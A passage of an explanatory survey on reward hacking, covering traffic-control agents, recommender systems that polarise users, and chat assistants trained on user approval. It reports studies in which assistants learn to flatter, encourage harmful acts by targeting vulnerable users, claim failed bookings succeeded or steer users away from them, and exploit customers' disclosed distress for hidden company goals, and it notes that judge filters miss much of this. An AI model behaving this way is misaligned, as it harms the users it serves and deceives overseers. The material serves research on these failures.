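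A "no" in the table means only that increasing the network's size did no harm, and there are other ways to make an agent more capable. Larger networks did no harm with the Riverraid proxy that gave too little weight to smooth movement, but longer training did. The proxy and the true reward rose together at first, and then the true reward fell. In traffic, giving the agent finer control of acceleration lowered the true reward and left the proxy reward roughly unchanged.

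### When a good proxy stops being good

Average speed is a sensible measure of traffic as long as people drive normally. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) build their definition of reward hacking on this observation in *Correlated Proxies*. Skalse and colleagues had set a standard under which almost every proxy is open to hacking, and Laidlaw and colleagues wanted a less demanding one. They also wanted to exclude measures that nobody would choose as a proxy, such as the negative of the true reward. An agent trained on that would do terribly, but its failure would hardly count as hacking.

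Their definition starts with a base policy, which in the traffic task is an imitation of human driving. The designers run it and record the proxy reward and the true reward for each situation and action. The measure qualifies as a proxy if the two have a positive correlation, *r*. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. An agent may seek out situations that the base policy rarely or never reaches, where the proxy may be badly wrong. When Laidlaw and colleagues simulated human driving, higher speeds went with shorter commutes. When they trained an agent on speed, it blocked the ramp, and the correlation no longer held.

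Pan and colleagues had found a negative correlation in the merging task, the only negative one among the cases they checked. The two findings are compatible because the correlation between two rewards depends on the driving policy. Pan and colleagues measured it under two policies from training, one from the first 1 per cent and one from the point where the proxy reward was highest, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues measured it under human-like driving. A designer who checks the correlation on ordinary traffic therefore learns little about whether it will hold once the agent takes over. In other tasks, Pan and colleagues saw hacking even though the correlation was strongly positive.

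The definition compares only total true reward, which is a weakness when several groups are involved. Laidlaw and colleagues define the true reward in traffic as the negative of everyone's total commute time. If a policy saved highway drivers ten hours in total and delayed ramp drivers by nine, it would have a higher true reward than the base policy, so it would not count as hacking. Blocking the ramp does count, because the delay there outweighed everyone else's gains.

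### Keeping the agent close to ordinary driving

Human drivers rarely stop on a ramp indefinitely. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore penalise the agent for spending time in combinations of situation and action that are rare under the base policy. They compare the two policies' occupancy measures, which are discounted counts of visits to each combination, expressed as shares of the total. For each combination, they divide the agent's share by the base policy's share. They then average these ratios, weighting each by the agent's share, and subtract one. The result is the chi-squared divergence, *D*, which is zero when the two policies behave identically.

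Suppose ordinary drivers spend 1 per cent of their time stationary on the ramp, while the agent spends 20 per cent there and divides the rest of its time as they do. The ratio of the agent's share of time to the drivers' is 20 on the ramp and about 0.81 elsewhere, so *D* is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 0.81 − 1, or about 3.65. The agent then maximises its proxy reward minus a multiple of the square root of *D*.

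A theorem supports this choice:

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − *r*²) × *D*)) / *r*

Both gains are improvements over the base policy, in standard deviations of the relevant reward under that policy. In the ramp example, if *r* is 0.5, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the proxy rises by more than about 1.65 standard deviations. If *r* is 0.9, a rise of 0.83 is enough. A better proxy therefore allows the agent to move further from ordinary behaviour. The guarantee applies only if the agent never does anything the base policy never does. It may also be of no use, since Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but no policy makes the right-hand side positive.

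The usual penalty in RLHF instead compares the probabilities that the two policies give to each action. It uses KL divergence, which grows with the logarithm of the ratio. A ratio of 20 counts as about 3, so this penalizes rare behaviour less. Comparing actions can also miss small changes that add up. In the insulin task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks almost normal at every step, yet the patient's glucose can drift far outside the healthy range.

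Laidlaw and colleagues tested the remedy on the merging task and several others. In their insulin task, health is the true reward and saving money is the proxy, the reverse of Pan and colleagues' setup. The table shows the median true reward over five training runs. Traffic and insulin values are in thousands, and numbers closer to zero are better. Both penalties use the chi-squared divergence at the strength that worked best.

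| Policy | Traffic | Pandemic | Insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 |
| Trained on the proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 |
| Penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 |
| Penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 |

Without a penalty, the traffic agent did about 25 times worse than human-like driving, although the researchers had tuned the training to ensure hacking. With the occupancy penalty, it achieved 84 per cent of the improvement over the base policy that training on the true reward produced. The ordinary penalty on actions did almost as well in traffic, so the evidence for comparing occupancy comes from the other tasks, where the penalty on actions did not improve on the base policy at all.

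### What the penalty costs

Staying close to the base policy rules out good behaviour that the base policy never shows. The lost improvement can be large. In the pandemic task, the agent with the occupancy penalty made only 11 per cent of the possible improvement. The penalty also does not depend on who gains or loses. If ordinary drivers already treated people on the ramp badly, an agent that stayed close to ordinary driving would probably do so too.

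The strength of the penalty has to be about right. In traffic, a quarter of the best strength gave a true reward of −54.35, almost as bad as no penalty. Half the best strength gave a good median of −1.35, but results varied so widely between runs that the policy must have hacked the reward in some of them. Five times the best strength gave −1.85, losing more than half the gain over the base policy. The theorem suggests a formula for setting the strength, but it requires *r*, which a designer who cannot measure the true reward can only guess. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, point out that Laidlaw and colleagues chose the setting that gave the best true reward, which a designer could not do in practice.

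The method also needs a second network to estimate the occupancy ratios. Liu and colleagues found that the original version trained this network too little, so agents still reached situations that the base policy never visits. Training it for longer reduced the problem. Their own method trains the agent to do as well as possible under the worst of all possible true rewards with a given correlation to the proxy. The resulting policies did better in the worst case than those trained with the occupancy penalty, and remained competitive on the actual true reward. A designer still has to choose the correlation, which Liu and colleagues set to 0.3 for traffic.

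Another approach is to repair the proxy. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) pair runs by the trained agent with runs by the base policy and ask which is better. From the answers they learn a correction to the proxy, which mainly lowers the reward for behaviour that the proxy had overrated. The agent then trains on the corrected proxy, and the process repeats. The repaired rewards gave better results than penalties like those of Laidlaw and colleagues, which did not work well because the base policies were too weak. Traffic was the only task in which the method never led all the alternatives by a statistically significant margin.

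Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues generated the answers from the true reward, with some random error, so the simulated judge's answers reflected the ramp drivers' commutes. A human judge who watched only the highway might prefer the run with the blocked ramp, and the correction would then make the proxy worse.

### Larger systems since 2022

The 2022 experiments used very small networks by today's standards. One of the networks that handled merging acceptably had a single hidden layer of four units. Pan and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more pronounced as models grew, unless designers took countermeasures. Later work confirms that capable language models still exploit their rewards, but it does not show that reward hacking increases steadily with capability.

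*SpecBench* (2026) compared coding agents' scores on tests they could see with their scores on held-out tests. Stronger models had smaller gaps between the two, the opposite of the 2022 trend, though even the strongest had some gap. These models differ in much more than size, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of capability as the merging experiment did. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varied the size of models that handle images and text. Larger models hacked less often, but the largest, with 32 billion parameters, still had a hacking rate of 11.9 per cent with the better of two rewards. Hacking was much worse at the same size with the poorer reward, so a larger model did not make up for a badly designed reward.

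Results from small models can also reverse in large ones. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) studied methods that train a model to behave more consistently. These methods reduced reward hacking in 58 per cent of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, but in none of ten runs at 70 billion, where it increased on average. Ten runs of one kind of training are limited evidence, but they support Pan and colleagues' warning about extrapolating from smaller agents. None of these comparisons shows whether large language models have sudden thresholds like the one in the merging task.

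The failures may also be harder to see. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, hacking in these systems rarely looks like total failure at the task. More often, the model learns to produce work that looks good to its evaluator. A plausible answer that serves the user badly is much easier to miss than a car parked on the ramp. How often this happens in ordinary use is uncertain. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of the experiments, accepts that reasoning models can game their tasks but leaves open whether they would do so under natural conditions.

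## Recommender systems that serve users, creators and the platform

A recommender system can change what its users like and which creators keep making things for them, whereas a traffic controller can change how fast people travel but not where they want to go. A reward based on clicks can therefore rise because users' tastes have changed, and it can rise while creators are quitting.

### What a click measures

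A recommender trained by reinforcement learning chooses each item based on how the user responded to recent recommendations. It receives a reward when the user clicks, presses "like" or keeps watching. Its objective is the total reward over a series of recommendations, so an item that few people click can still be worth showing if it leads to more clicks later. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) note in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* that major platforms such as Facebook have begun to use such systems.

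Platforms often combine several signals. On Kwai, a short-video app with more than 100 million users, one model predicts how long a user will watch each video and whether they will like or share it. As Chen, Liu and colleagues explain in *Creator-Side Recommender System* (2025), a weighted sum of these predictions determines what the user sees. Every component of the sum describes the same user's behaviour, even though the sum resembles a combined reward for several stakeholders.

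*Incorporating System-Level Objectives into Recommender Systems* (Abdollahpouri, 2019) lists the usual stakeholders, which are users, creators or sellers, and the platform. Advertisers also have a stake, and *Recommending With, Not For* (Ekstrand, Razi and colleagues, 2025) adds the people an item is about, such as a community in a news story. Clicks and watch time suit the platform fairly well if it earns money from attention, but they record what users do, which is only a partial guide to what is good for them. Advertisers want attention too, but they may object to the video beside their advertisement. Creators on Kwai cannot see how long people watch their videos, though Chen and colleagues found that likes and comments encourage them to post again. A click gives no information about the people in the news story.

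### A recommender that polarises its users

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the term "user tampering" for a policy that changes users' opinions because the change increases later engagement. The test is to compare the policy with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations could not affect opinions. If the two ever recommend different items in the same situation, the original policy exploits user tampering.

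The simulation has five users and three news sources: one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. A strongly left-wing user clicks on 40 per cent of left-wing articles and 10 per cent of the others. A centrist clicks on 40 per cent of centrist articles and 20 per cent of the others. The other three users are a moderate left-winger and two right-wingers who mirror the left-wing pair. The agent makes 30 recommendations to a user and earns one point for each click. Its only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of them the user clicked.

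Kasirzadeh and Evans also built in a polarising effect, based on research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can make people more polarised. Whenever a left-wing or right-wing user receives an article from the opposing side, their probability of clicking on articles from their own side rises by a random factor, up to a limit of 75 per cent.

Suppose that each opposing article raises the probability by a tenth. If the agent shows the strongly left-wing user 30 left-wing articles, it can expect 12 clicks. If it shows seven right-wing articles first, it can expect less than one click from them, but the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles rises to 75 per cent. The agent can then expect about 17 clicks from the remaining 23 articles, which are all left-wing, for a total of about 18.

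The agent used Q-learning, which estimates the total future reward of each action in each situation and picks the action with the highest estimate. For roughly the first quarter of the series, it showed left-wing users centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter it showed them mainly right-wing articles, although they seldom clicked on them. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed the centrist, whose opinions it could not shift, articles that matched their original preferences. The agent went through the same stages when Kasirzadeh and Evans tested it on four users who were not included in its training.

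The simulation shows that a reward for clicks can teach an agent to polarise people if polarisation works in this way. It gives no evidence that polarisation does work this way, because the researchers built the effect into the simulated users. Nothing ever moderates these users' opinions, and they read nothing outside the platform. The agent also had an advantage over commercial systems, because Kasirzadeh and Evans chose a simple form of Q-learning that is guaranteed to approach the best policy eventually. Versions that use large neural networks have no such guarantee.

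Kasirzadeh and Evans also compared the agent with a crude alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the series and then kept to the source with the best record. This alternative earned a similar reward, and they find it worrying that repeated training kept producing the polarising policy instead of a safer one. But random recommendations include some from the opposing side, so the alternative must have polarised users a little too. The comparison therefore does not show how much reward an agent would lose if it never polarised anyone.

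Designers could reward the agent for the clicks predicted by a fixed model of the user's original tastes, so that it gets no extra reward for changing those tastes. But people's tastes also change for other reasons, and someone who became interested in politics independently would still see very little political content. Kasirzadeh and Evans suggest dividing the system into parts that represent different stakeholders, and using reinforcement learning for every part except the one that represents users. The system could then plan ahead for creators without learning to manipulate their audience.

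### Creators who leave

Recommender systems need to plan ahead because creators may leave if their audience is too small. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, give an example with two creators and eight users. Five users prefer the first creator, three prefer the second, and a creator who reaches fewer than four users leaves. If the system shows everyone their favourite, the second creator leaves and the three users who preferred that creator are much worse off. One of the other five users is almost indifferent between the two creators. Showing that user the second creator's work keeps both creators on the platform and leaves the user and the first creator only slightly worse off. The first plan would score higher on immediate satisfaction, so designers who measured only that would see the problem only after the second creator had left.

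Guaranteeing every creator a minimum audience can help small creators stay, but it also protects work that nobody wants. *Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) gives an example in which three creators share 210 recommendations. The first creator is the best match for 200 of them, the second for the other 10, and the third makes poor work that no group of users likes. Creators tend to leave if they receive less than a tenth of the total. If every recommendation goes to the best match, the second creator receives about 5 per cent and has about a 0.5 per cent chance of staying. Guaranteeing each creator a tenth would raise the second creator's share to 21 recommendations, but it would also give 21 to the third.

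Zhan, Christakopoulou and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Content Provider Aware Recommender Systems*, trained an agent to predict which creators would benefit most. In their simulation, 50 users and 10 creators interact over 20 rounds. A user's reward from an item depends on its quality and how well its topic suits them. A creator's satisfaction rises the more their work is recommended and enjoyed, and falls when nobody sees it. Creators make more items when their satisfaction is rising and leave if it drops below a threshold, and no new creators arrive.

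The agent maximises

(1 − λ) × user utility + λ × creators' utility

where each utility is a total of future rewards, with later ones discounted slightly, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1. On a large platform, it would take too long to work out how each recommendation affects every creator. Zhan and colleagues therefore consider only the recommended creator, and estimate how much better that creator's future would be with the recommendation than without it. This uplift leads to the same policy as the full sum, provided that creators who miss out react in the same way no matter who takes their place.

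In the main version, a creator's satisfaction grows roughly with the logarithm of the attention they have received, as utility did in the twelve-unit example. The agent therefore promoted less established creators, who gained most from each recommendation. With λ at 0.6 or below, creators gained and users lost little. At some settings, users did better than under an agent that considered only them. When λ was close to 1, users lost noticeably but still did better than with random recommendations.

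These benefits depended on the logarithm. In the main version, adding up logarithms worked much like the product rule. Zhan and colleagues also tried a version in which satisfaction grew in direct proportion to attention, and faster for one group of creators than for another. The agent recommended the faster group more. The creators' total reward rose, but fewer creators stayed on the platform. Although the reward included creators' satisfaction, adding it together hid the collapse of the slower group. Zhan and colleagues suggest that an agent meant to keep creators on a platform should be rewarded for raising each creator's chance of staying.

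Chen and colleagues tested a system for creators on Kwai itself. For each new video, it picks 200 users who are likely to respond in ways the creator can see, such as likes and comments. The platform gave these matches 2 per cent of the places in users' feeds. The system allows each user at most ten matched videos at a time. Without this limit, it assigned more than 10,000 videos to some users and none to many others.

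Kuaishou, the company behind Kwai, divided both users and creators into groups. Users in the test group saw only videos by creators in that group, because sharing creators between groups would have let the change affect the comparison group too. After 21 days, the number of creators posting each day was 2.9 per cent higher than under the old system, which already gave new videos some priority. The researchers, almost all of whom worked for Kuaishou, report that the number of daily users and the time they spent watching did not fall, but they give no figures. The number of creators posting is also an indirect measure of creators' interests, since it does not show what they earn or whether they are satisfied.

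### YouTube's changes of target

YouTube has twice changed the target of its recommender. In *On YouTube's Recommendation System*, the company explains that by 2011 it had noticed a problem with clicks. Someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match might click on several promising titles and find only fans talking about the match, yet each click counted as a success. In 2012 YouTube added watch time as a target, and views immediately fell by 20 per cent. The fall shows that the new target changed the system's behaviour, but not whether viewers were better off, because views were close to the old proxy and a better system might need fewer clicks.

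Watch time was also a flawed measure, because people sometimes regret the hours they spend watching. YouTube now asks some viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts time as "valued watchtime" only if the video earns four or five. Most viewers do not answer, so a model predicts the ratings they would have given. YouTube checks these predictions against held-out answers, which are real ratings not used to train the model. This check can detect poor predictions, but not whether the ratings themselves are a poor guide to what is good for the viewer.

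YouTube and Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, disagree about how far satisfaction has replaced engagement in YouTube's recommender. A YouTube spokeswoman told Fortune in 2019 that the recommender had focused on satisfaction since 2016, and on a current help page YouTube gives long-term viewer satisfaction as one of its two goals. Mozilla argues that the platform still puts engagement first, citing a 2019 paper by Google engineers. YouTube does not publish the weight it gives each signal, so outsiders cannot easily tell who is right.

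Even an accurate measure of viewers' satisfaction does not account for the interests of other people. YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat. It therefore employs evaluators to judge whether videos are misleading or potentially harmful, trains a model on their judgements, and demotes "borderline" videos that come close to breaking its rules. YouTube reports that after it began doing this in 2019, American viewers spent 70 per cent less time on borderline videos recommended from channels they did not subscribe to. This gives the wider public some protection, but YouTube decides what counts as misleading or harmful.

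### Facebook's points for comments

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its News Feed would favour "meaningful social interactions", especially conversations among friends and family. In 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported how the scoring worked, using internal documents copied by Frances Haugen, a former employee. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction five and a substantial comment 30. An angry argument could therefore score as high as a friendly conversation, and far higher than a post that people only liked.

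Facebook's researchers warned that publishers and political parties were making their posts more sensational to suit the new scoring. One Polish party estimated that its posts had gone from an even mix of positive and negative to 80 per cent negative. Both the ranking system and the people whose posts it ranked were adapting to the proxy. The documents are good evidence of what staff believed and what parties told them, but they do not establish how much the change affected the public. Facebook replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before it existed.

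### How much harm engagement ranking does

Experiments have found less effect on users' politics than many critics expected. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 American election. These users spent much less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content but more from untrustworthy sources. The change had no measurable effect on their polarisation. Critics later pointed out that Facebook had taken emergency measures against misinformation during the study, so the comparison was not with its usual ranking. The experiment also changed the feed for only some users, so it cannot show how parties and publishers would behave if the ranking changed for everyone.

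The evidence on YouTube is similar. *Subscriptions and External Links Help Drive Resentful Users to Alternative and Extremist YouTube Channels* (2023) used the browsing records of about 1,200 Americans in 2020. Most viewing of extremist channels came from a small group who already held resentful views, and YouTube rarely recommended these channels to people who did not subscribe to them. The records date from after YouTube began demoting borderline videos, so they cannot rule out that the earlier system recommended extremist channels more often. YouTube also claims that borderline videos are no more engaging than others on average, and that demoting tabloid-style videos raised total watch time by 0.5 per cent over two and a half months. If that is right, YouTube protected the public at no loss to itself, but only the company has the data.

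*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter, found clearer harm. It compared the tweets that the engagement ranking chose for each user with the latest tweets from accounts the user followed. The ranking showed users more angry tweets and more tweets hostile to political opponents. Users did not prefer the political tweets it chose, so ranking by engagement served them poorly on politics.

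Other researchers have asked users to design feeds for themselves. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults arranged their own news feeds, and the results were less like an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) interviewed people about what they wanted to see and built feeds to match. Participants preferred these feeds 48 per cent of the time and the baseline feed 29 per cent of the time, and otherwise had no preference. The benefit of asking users what they want depends on the method, because when people stated their wishes through a structured manual process instead, the result was close to a tie, at 33 per cent to 28.

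An intervention meant to help users can also backfire if the recommender learns from their response to it. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) examines a campaign against late-night viewing on a major short-video platform. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform raised the ranking of short videos in which celebrities urged viewers to rest. Among the randomly chosen users in the campaign, late-night use rose by 14.75 per cent and overall use by 2.18 per cent during the campaign week. Use remained higher for several weeks afterwards.

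Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had been showing some users fewer celebrity videos than they would have liked. In their account, these users' response to the reminders revealed that preference, and the system then recommended more of the same kind of content. Luo and colleagues regard this as a better match between users and videos, and some users may have agreed. But the experiment measured how much people used the platform and did not ask whether they were glad to have stayed up. The recommender learned from the reminders as it would from any other videos, so it counted the behaviour that the campaign was meant to prevent as a success.

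## Chat assistants trained on their users' approval

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among existing videos, a chat assistant writes its own replies and can fit them to what a person has just told it. Many services let users rate a reply with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Developers have good reasons to train on these ratings, which are free and reflect how satisfied their customers are. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what an assistant learns when some users approve of replies that harm them.

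### Training on simulated users

Williams and colleagues started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training and behaved well in almost all their tests. They built four settings:

- In the therapy setting, users describe a problem such as gambling or an urge to steal, and want the assistant to tell them to go ahead.
- In the advice setting, users are undecided about doing something harmful for the first time, such as smoking.
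- In the booking setting, the assistant tries to book a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking software always returns an error that the user cannot see.
- In the political setting, users ask questions that reveal their views.

Other language models played the users and rated each reply from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They then trained the assistant to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely. The updated assistant held the next round of conversations. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, suits this feedback because it needs only single replies marked good or bad, whereas most RLHF needs people to compare two replies to the same message. Williams and colleagues use it as a stand-in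 for the stronger reinforcement learning methods they expect developers to have later.

When every user rewarded harmful replies, the assistant began to produce them within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use and theft in the therapy setting and left out the risks in the advice setting. It agreed with political views, however extreme. When a booking failed, it often claimed success or tried to talk the user out of the trip. Models with up to 27 billion parameters from another family, Gemma-2, also became much more harmful.

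### Two users in a hundred

Most people with a gambling problem would probably not reward a therapist for telling them to gamble. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the therapy experiment but made only some of the users manipulable, meaning the assistant could earn a better rating from them by harmful means. Notes at the start of each conversation described the manipulable users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent.

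Even when only 2 per cent of users were manipulable, the assistant learned to encourage those users' harmful behaviour while giving everyone else proper advice. The researchers also tested a version trained with 10 per cent manipulable users, using two sets of notes about the same man. He had been off methamphetamine for three days and was thinking of taking some to get through his shifts. The assistant told him to take the drug when the notes described him as dependent on the chatbot, but when they described him as open to other ways of handling stress, it warned him about relapse and offered to help him find alternatives.

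This behaviour earns higher ratings. Suppose 98 of every 100 users rate sound advice 7 and harmful encouragement 2, while the other two rate the advice 3 and the encouragement 9.

| Policy | Average rating | Lowest rating from any user |
|---|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 6.92 | 3 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 2.14 | 2 |
| Encouragement for the two manipulable users only | 7.04 | 7 |

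Targeting the two users gives the highest average, and would do so no matter how few such users there were, because the assistant loses nothing with the others. If the assistant could not tell users apart, encouraging all of them would raise the average only if more than about 45 per cent were manipulable. The danger therefore depends much more on whether the assistant can recognise vulnerable people than on how many there are.

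In the traffic example, an average hid the ramp drivers' loss. Here the two harmed users' ratings rise from 3 to 9, so a developer who separated the ratings by user would still see no loss. The worst-off rule would favour the targeting even more strongly than the average, since the targeting raises the lowest rating from 3 to 7. The problem is using the rating to measure the user's interests.

The assistant can learn to target manipulable users even when nothing describes them as gullible. In another version, half the users were manipulable and the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red for manipulable users and blue for the rest. The assistant learned to target users who liked red faster than it had learned from the original notes. When Williams and colleagues gave both groups identical opening messages, so that the assistant could tell them apart only from the later conversation,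 it behaved harmfully in 75 per cent of conversations with manipulable users and 20 per cent with the others.

### Safety training and model judges

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first, mixing examples of safe behaviour into every round of training, had little effect in the therapy setting, even when they made up as much as three-quarters of the data. It did improve the assistant's results on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (the tendency to agree with or flatter the user), so a developer who relied on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

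The tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Assistants trained entirely on manipulable users often scored about the same as the original model, and the assistant trained with 2 per cent manipulable users showed no difference from it. The test questions rarely contained the cues that set off the harmful behaviour.

The second remedy used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, as a judge that removed harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried giving the judge a plain instruction, a list of principles, or a five-point scale of harm. They also used the rejected conversations as bad examples instead of discarding them. These filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best.

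The filters failed for different reasons in different settings. In the therapy and political settings, the judge removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the assistant still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones that remained. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the assistant learned to steer users away from booking instead. The judge missed much of this, even though it was given the error message and told that hiding such errors was deceptive.

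### How far the result extends

This was an early experiment on small models, and parts of it were artificial; real booking software, for example, does not fail every time. Williams and colleagues did not test real users because of cost and ethical problems. They argue that the 2 per cent result makes the lack of real users less of a weakness, since a developer need only accept that a few real people would reward bad advice. But the assistant must also recognise those people, and real conversations may contain weaker clues than written notes about a user's character.

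Some later evidence comes from assistants that manipulate because of their instructions. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 15 models acting as a company's customer assistant. In one case, an airline customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund. Without further instructions, the model recommended the refund every time. When the airline's hidden instructions were to promote the voucher, the model recommended it and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

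Fourteen of the 15 models promoted what the company wanted, and 12 used the customer's distress or money troubles to do so. Among the nine open-source models, the rate of such exploitation was 10.4 percentage points higher when customers said money was tight than when they said it was no problem. Mentioning anxiety raised the rate by 6.7 points. Customers who admitted knowing little about the subject were exploited slightly less than those who claimed some knowledge. One recent model, GPT-6.1-sol, almost never followed the hidden goal. These results show that many current models can use a disclosed weakness against a customer without any special training, but they don't show that training on approval produces targeting.

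Model judges remain unreliable at detecting exploitative replies. Jiang and colleagues found that judges given only a written instruction averaged at most 62 per cent accuracy, when guessing would have given 50. Detectors trained for the task reached 79 per cent but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training.

Researchers have also begun to measure the effects on people. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, Britain and India. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues, in which people took advice from a GPT-4o assistant with a hidden objective. Their odds of choosing the worse option rose five- to eightfold, yet they still rated the assistant as helpful. Real people, like the simulated users, can approve of advice that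 works against them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trained GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, partly on its users' approval in a 2025 update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), the company's reinforcement learning combines several reward signals, such as those for correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

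OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment and does not give the weights. A change in weights alone could be enough to favour flattery. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering reply one point below a frank one, while users' ratings put it two points above. If the primary signal has 80 per cent of the weight, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.4 points lower than the frank one's. If that weight falls to 60 per cent and both signals' scores stay the same, the flattering reply's combined score is 0.2 points higher.

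Before release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Such trials measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use. The ratings were the same kind of evidence as the new reward, so a model that had learned to please users could be expected to do well on both. The ratings therefore did not independently measure whether the model gave good advice.

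OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its expert testers did not identify sycophancy by name, but some were concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the favourable figures and released the update because users in the trial had liked it. It later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday 28 April it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the behaviour to too much attention to short-term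 feedback. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI does not estimate how many of them the update harmed. Its accounts contain no evidence that the model singled out vulnerable users, as Williams and colleagues' assistant did.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials go well. It also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

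### When training increases agreement

In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when optimisation makes a model more likely to agree with a user's false belief. Under RLHF's usual penalty for moving away from the base policy, the optimal policy is found by multiplying each reply's original probability by *e*^(β*r*) and rescaling the probabilities to add up to 1. Here *r* is the reply's reward, and β is larger when the penalty is weaker.

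If agreeing with the user scores one point more than correcting them, and β is 1, training multiplies the odds of agreement by about 2.7. A model that had agreed half the time would then agree 73 per cent of the time, while one that had agreed 1 per cent of the time would agree less than 3 per cent. A biased reward therefore does the most damage where the model was about as likely to agree with the user as to correct them before training.

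Shapira and colleagues measured how often rewards have this bias, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of replies increased, the one they kept agreed with the user more often on those questions and less often on the rest. Stronger optimisation can thus make a model less truthful on a large minority of questions while making it more truthful on most.

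Shapira and colleagues suspect that the bias is worse when the person who asks the question also rates the answer, as is usual with thumbs-up ratings, because someone with a false belief may prefer a reply that agrees with it. They have not yet tested this. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from increasing it. Applying the penalty requires a reliable way to detect agreement with a false belief, and a model trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

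### Competing for customers, voters and readers

Approval can also come from an audience choosing between competitors. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. The models worked from real product descriptions, candidates' biographies and news articles, with instructions to keep to the facts. For each item, a model wrote two messages, and twenty people simulated by GPT-4o-mini said what they thought of them and chose the one they preferred.

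El and Zou then trained the model to imitate the winning message and the reasoning that led to it. This is supervised fine-tuning on selected examples rather than reinforcement learning in the strict sense, because the losing message is discarded and no numerical reward adjusts the model as it acts. This training still favours whatever the audience likes. A second version, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments.

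The table gives the results for text feedback. The win rate is how often the audience preferred the trained model's message to the original model's, so 50 per cent would mean no improvement. The last two columns show how many messages contained false or unsupported claims, according to a detector based on GPT-4o.

| Task | Model | Win rate after training | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
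|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
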